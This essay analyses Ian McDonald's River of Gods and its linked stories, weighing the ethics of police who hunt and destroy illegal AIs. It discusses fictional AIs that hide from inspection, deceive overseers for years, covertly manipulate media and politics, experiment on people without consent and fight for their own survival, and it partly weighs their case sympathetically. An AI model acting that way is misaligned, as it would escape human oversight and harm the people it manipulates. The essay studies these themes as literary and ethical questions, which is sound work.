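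A uniform ban is hard to reach, because each country that signs makes it more profitable for others to stay out. Experts also move abroad. According to Green Man Review, Thomas Lull, a leading American scientist, disappeared four years before the novel opens, after apparently losing a battle against the new limits on AI. He turns up in a village in South India.

It would also help if governments controlled the hardware that powerful AIs need, instead of judging AIs by how human they seem. The chips in the narrator's head are a named model, made under licence from BioScan of Bangalore, so an investigator could start with a list of BioScan's customers. This might well have caught Ashok. Hardware controls would be much less effective against a Generation Three AI, which runs on ordinary machines all over the world.

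That AI would still be the hardest case if every country signed the ban and enforced it honestly. It has no single location to raid, and each of its parts could pass inspection. To find it, the police would have to look at what large numbers of programs were doing together, across company networks and national borders, instead of testing them one by one. That would mean monitoring nearly everything people in Bharat use AI for, which would take a far more intrusive law than the one the Americans are asking for.

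## The moral cost of policing minds

The police have a good case for hunting illegal AIs. Generation Three AIs are far beyond human control, they hide in ordinary networks, and at least one of them meddles in human lives on a large scale. Mr. Nandha knows only part of this, but the danger he fears is real.

Shaheen Badoor Khan, the chief adviser to Bharat's prime minister, gets into a relationship with Tal, the soap opera's set designer. Tal is a "nute", a person who has had surgery to give up their gender. Shenoy writes that the affair threatens both Tal's career and the government, and that the journalist Najia Askarzadah becomes an unwitting pawn of the opposition leader, N. K. Jivanjee. Jivanjee is very likely the soap-opera AI in another role. If so, an unelected AI helped bring down a government, and the prime minister died in the process.

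Some of this may be self-defence, since an AI that could live openly might have no reason to topple anybody. But self-defence doesn't explain why the AI studies people through *Town and Country* and the girl Aj. It experiments on them without asking, and would presumably do so even if no police were hunting it.

The police also have few alternatives to destroying a Generation Three AI, since nobody can imprison one as a court can imprison a smuggler. They have more options with smaller AIs. Mr. Nandha can apparently disable an AI without destroying it, and a program can be stored unharmed for as long as a court needs. An officer who seized a Level 2.85 on a palmer could freeze it. Reviewers don't describe the Krishna Cops doing this, and Publishers Weekly says that AIs are "violently destroyed" if they approach human intelligence. The argument for destruction is much weaker for the many AIs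 that the police can catch than for the few that can usually escape them.

### "I am made of memory"

Whether excommunication wrongs an AI depends on what kind of thing it is. Early in the novel, an AI tells Najia in an interview that it is "made of memory" and asks how that differs from her own identity. Mark Teppo describes the exchange in Strange Horizons without naming the AI, but it is probably the soap star who also tells her about failing Turing tests.

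The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of their own past. An AI with a continuous memory meets that standard about as well as anyone. Najia meets it less well because she has suppressed part of her childhood, which the AI eventually shows her.

But memory alone doesn't show that destroying an AI wrongs it. A diary holds memories too, and burning one may wrong its owner but not the diary. To be wronged, the AI must be somebody who has the memories and who can suffer or wants to go on living. A program built to pass as human would ask Najia the same question whether or not it met that condition, and this speaker, as part of an illegal AI, has an obvious interest in her answer. Teppo wonders whether India might count as alive because of its wealth of memory, which suggests that memory is too generous a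 test.

The AI's later conduct is better evidence, because its curiosity about Najia seems genuine. A mind that is curious, makes long plans and works hard to survive looks very much like it has something to lose. Ashok's horoscope program, which isn't sentient, does not. The Krishna Cops use the same word for destroying the AI, which may be close to murder, as for destroying the program, which is close to deleting a spreadsheet.

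Mr. Nandha doesn't seem to see a difference. Teppo's charge that he is the book's one unbeliever is partly religious, but a mind doesn't have to be holy, or even very clever, for killing it to be wrong. The same applies to the avatars in his gun. If they are more powerful than the AIs they catch, as Shenoy says, they have at least as good a claim to be minds, and the government has conscripted them to kill other minds.

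### The carrier and her demons

After her first night with the horoscope AI, the former goddess in "The Little Goddess" says that she and her "demon" had flowed together until there was "no place where we could say aeai ended and I began." Later that day, when Ashok's agent removes the program, she feels the sky die. She says she had been holy again and is now "just meat." She finds herself halfway up a giant sundial with no idea what she is doing there.

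The agent takes the AIs out of her with a glove, without surgery, trip after trip, which leaves her grieving and confused. She believes the police would cut the chips out of her brain, but that belief comes from Brihaspati, the chip designer among her AIs, which would not survive her arrest and so has its own reasons for wanting her to run. Her fear is still reasonable, since a police robot beheads the agent in the flower-sellers' street that same day.

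Her testimony also needs some care because she heard demons long before anyone gave her an AI. When she asks Ashok to make her well, and asks why she can't "just be one", he answers that there are no disorders, only adaptive behaviours, and then uses the split in her mind to carry AIs. Before the last run she asks him three times whether carrying five at once is safe, and he swallows and nods. She spends the next day fighting to turn "us" into "me" while the five programs interpret everything she looks at.

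A supporter of the ban could fairly say that Ashok did this to her, and that the police exist to stop men like him. She was about sixteen, had run away from her husband without a rupee, and had nowhere else to go. But Ashok wanted to use her skull only because he expected Awadh to make his AIs illegal.

The bus journey through Nepal is the hardest part of the story to judge. When a baby screams two rows ahead, the young woman says it was Nasatya, the medical AI, "who made me get out of my seat". She thinks the mother handed her the child because Nasatya had put a tone of command into her voice. When the engine starts to burn, the engineering AI gets her up and then goes back to "his place". A Krishna Cop could argue that the law exists precisely to stop AIs from moving a person's body like this.

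The baby gets the right diagnosis, the bus doesn't catch fire, and her plan to settle in the mountains seems to be her own. She alternates between "I" and "we", and she expects never to be lonely with "a houseful of demons". The five AIs give her company and a livelihood. Destroying them would also take away a large part of the person she has decided to be, so it's hard to see how an officer could call it a rescue.

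### Esha and the outlawed husband

In "The Djinn's Wife", a woman named Esha marries an AI, the diplomat and soap star A. J. Rao. *The 2007 Hugo Award* (2007), a review of that year's shortlisted novelettes, explains why. Esha grew up in the slums, and only her talent and ambition keep her from going back. Years of having to please people, as a dancer and as a possible bride, have left her "brittle and angry", and Rao looks like a way out.

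An elderly relative tells Esha that marrying Rao is "like marrying a Muslim ...", and adds that he is not a real person. Esha marries him anyway. According to Vector, the couple have the wedding of the season and find an unorthodox way to make love.

The marriage has troubles apart from the law. Esha discovers that she has opted out of humanity, and when she understands how inhuman her husband is, she can't live with him. The Hugo review compares the story to Bluebeard, the folk tale of a wife who opens a forbidden room and finds the bodies of her husband's earlier wives. In that reading, the story punishes the wife for her unconventional choice of mate. Vector gives a kinder explanation, that a resistance to change helps to doom the couple. The two readings disagree about whether Rao is dangerous or merely strange, the same question the Hamilton Acts are supposed to settle.

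When Awadh signs the Acts, Rao becomes what Vector calls "an instant rogue", though he has done nothing new. A smuggler can stop smuggling when the law changes, but Rao could comply only by becoming less intelligent. Hiding would also be harder for him than for almost any other AI in Delhi, because he works as a diplomat and appears on television.

The law gives Esha a horrible power over her husband. She can get rid of him by helping the police, but trying to save him would make her a criminal too, because the Krishna Cops also hunt people who shelter AIs. Neither review reveals what she does or what part a Krishna Cop plays in it. In Charles Perrault's version of "Bluebeard", the wife's brothers arrive at the last moment and kill the husband. If McDonald followed this pattern, the Krishna Cops would take the brothers' role.

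The marriage has problems apart from the Acts. Unhappy couples normally separate, and both partners live. But once Awadh has signed, one partner here is under sentence of death, and anything the other does about her own unhappiness may help to carry it out.

### Aj

The AIs are the first to harm Aj. Shenoy describes her as a young girl searching for her biological parents. Thomas Lull, the American scientist in hiding, feels compelled to protect her and follows her on her journey, as her power over machines emerges. A reader reviewing the novel on Worlds Without End says she can stop robot armies with one hand.

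Her full name, Ajmera Rao, is oddly close to A. J. Rao. Since the AIs use both the girl and the soap's cast as tools, McDonald may have meant readers of the later story to notice the resemblance.

Aj doesn't know where she came from, and her life serves somebody else's research. Nobody appears to have asked her whether she wanted to be used this way. This is a serious wrong, and probably the best argument in the novel for having Krishna Cops.

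Aj is also in danger from the Krishna Cops, because Mr. Nandha is hunting a Generation Three AI and she is one of its instruments. His gun works on people as well as programs. If an officer treats her as equipment, he will kill a girl who never chose any of this, but if he treats her as a bystander, he leaves the AI with a servant who can turn the army's robots around. The Hamilton Acts rank AIs by Level but give no useful guidance on someone who is both a person and part of an AI.

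Neither Shenoy nor Vector reveals how Aj's story ends or whether Mr. Nandha is involved. Teppo says only that some of the novel's storylines end "tragically and abruptly."

### Mr. Nandha at home

Vector calls the Nandhas' marriage, the only one in the novel, a match of "cold convenience". The review *RIVER OF GODS, by Ian McDonald* describes Parvati, a quiet woman from the country, as "trapped, unhappy and unfulfilled, at home". She is one of the novel's ten main characters, so McDonald gives her side of the marriage as well as her husband's.

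Mr. Nandha's marriage to Parvati is one of convenience and may well have been cold from the start, so his job may not be to blame. But the job gives him somewhere to go when things get worse at home, and protecting humanity is always a respectable excuse for being away. Parvati suffers much of the effect of his absence, though she never committed herself to his work.

Teppo doesn't give the details of how Mr. Nandha ends up, but says that Mr. Nandha is the only main character who doesn't find a way to rescue himself from his sins when the rains finally reach Varanasi. In Teppo's view, Mr. Nandha did his duty to the end, but it did not save him. Teppo doesn't seem to dislike the character, since he says he would happily read a whole novel about him.

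That judgment may be a little harsh. He was right that the AI was a threat, and a police officer who stopped to revere every suspect would be ineffective. But in Teppo's account he never wonders what he is killing, though he could have done so and still believed in the danger.

### Are the AIs a persecuted minority?

In his BookPage review, Grant writes that the high-level AIs "can be seen as symbols for any discriminated group". The stories offer a fair amount of support for this reading. The law condemns AIs for what they are, regardless of what they have done. Esha's relative immediately describes Rao in terms of religious prejudice. In "The Little Goddess", one of the child's guardians finds the palmer's hook behind her ear, calls it "pollution" and stamps on it. This is the language of untouchability, the Hindu practice of shunning people whose touch supposedly defiles. The guardian's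 heel also crushes the girl's fingertip, and the blood ends her time as a goddess.

Reading the hunt for AIs as a form of prejudice works best for harmless AIs, like the accountants and wedding planners that Ashok smuggles. It works less well for Esha's husband, Rao, because prejudice against human minorities usually rests on a false belief that they are different in kind, and Esha discovers that Rao really does differ in kind from humans.

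Reading the AIs as a stand-in for a real minority fails badly for Generation Three. Bigots have often accused a minority of secretly controlling the press and the government. In *River of Gods* the accusation is true, because a hidden AI runs the country's favourite programme and very probably one of its leading politicians. That reading makes the story confirm the bigots' worst theory, which is surely not what Grant had in mind. The AI doesn't behave much like an ally of the downtrodden either. If it is behind Jivanjee, it profits from the exposure of Tal, and such a scandal presumably works partly because the public looks down on nutes.

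### Are the Krishna Cops encounter specialists?

The other comparison comes from Irenees. Its review of the novel, part of a dossier on human rights in India, says in passing that in McDonald's future "encounter specialists are called Krishna cops".

These officers, known for killing suspects in shoot-outs, became famous during the campaign against Mumbai's gangs in the 1990s, when newspapers kept count of the gangsters they had shot. Police typically reported that the suspect had fired first. Human-rights groups and some courts found that officers had staged some of these shoot-outs, sometimes with a victim already in custody. In 2014 India's Supreme Court ruled that an independent team must investigate every death in a police shoot-out.

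The resemblance is real because a Krishna Cop decides on the spot that an AI is illegal and destroys it without a judge hearing the AI's side. The 2014 rules would require an investigation into the agent's death in the flower-sellers' street.

An encounter specialist who stages a shoot-out is breaking the law and has to lie about it, but Mr. Nandha is following the law when he excommunicates an AI. An honest inquiry would clear him, so anyone who objects has to take it up with the parliament that passed the law.

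The balance of power is different too. Police can safely hold a handcuffed gangster for trial, which is why shooting him is murder. Nobody can restrain a Generation Three AI, so police who destroy one could sincerely plead self-defence, a plea that is so often a lie in Mumbai. A horoscope program on a seized palmer is much more like the handcuffed gangster.

### Letting the enemy speak

McDonald has lived with emergency policing. He told Locus in 2006 that there were very few infringements of civil liberties he had not seen or even experienced in thirty years of conflict in Northern Ireland. In his view, people found a simple way out by engaging in real politics, which meant letting the "enemy" speak and learning what they wanted. "Maybe there's something in there you can live with," he said, and if there isn't, at least you will know.

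He was talking about human beings, and nothing in the interview applies the idea to AIs, but it is interesting to apply it to the novel. The Generation Three AIs seem to want a way out of this universe, and Bharat could probably have accepted that and might even have been glad to help. But nobody asks them what they want, and they get out through a secret investment firm and a good deal of political damage.

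Talks would have been much harder than in Belfast, though. An independent commission confirmed in 2005 that the IRA, the main republican armed group, had put its weapons beyond use. No commission could check the promises of a mind that is thousands of times more capable than its inspectors and has already deceived them for years. The AIs would also need a representative, and the one AI diplomat in these stories becomes an outlaw when Awadh signs the Acts. Any other AI that came forward to negotiate would reveal that it was intelligent enough for the police to destroy it.
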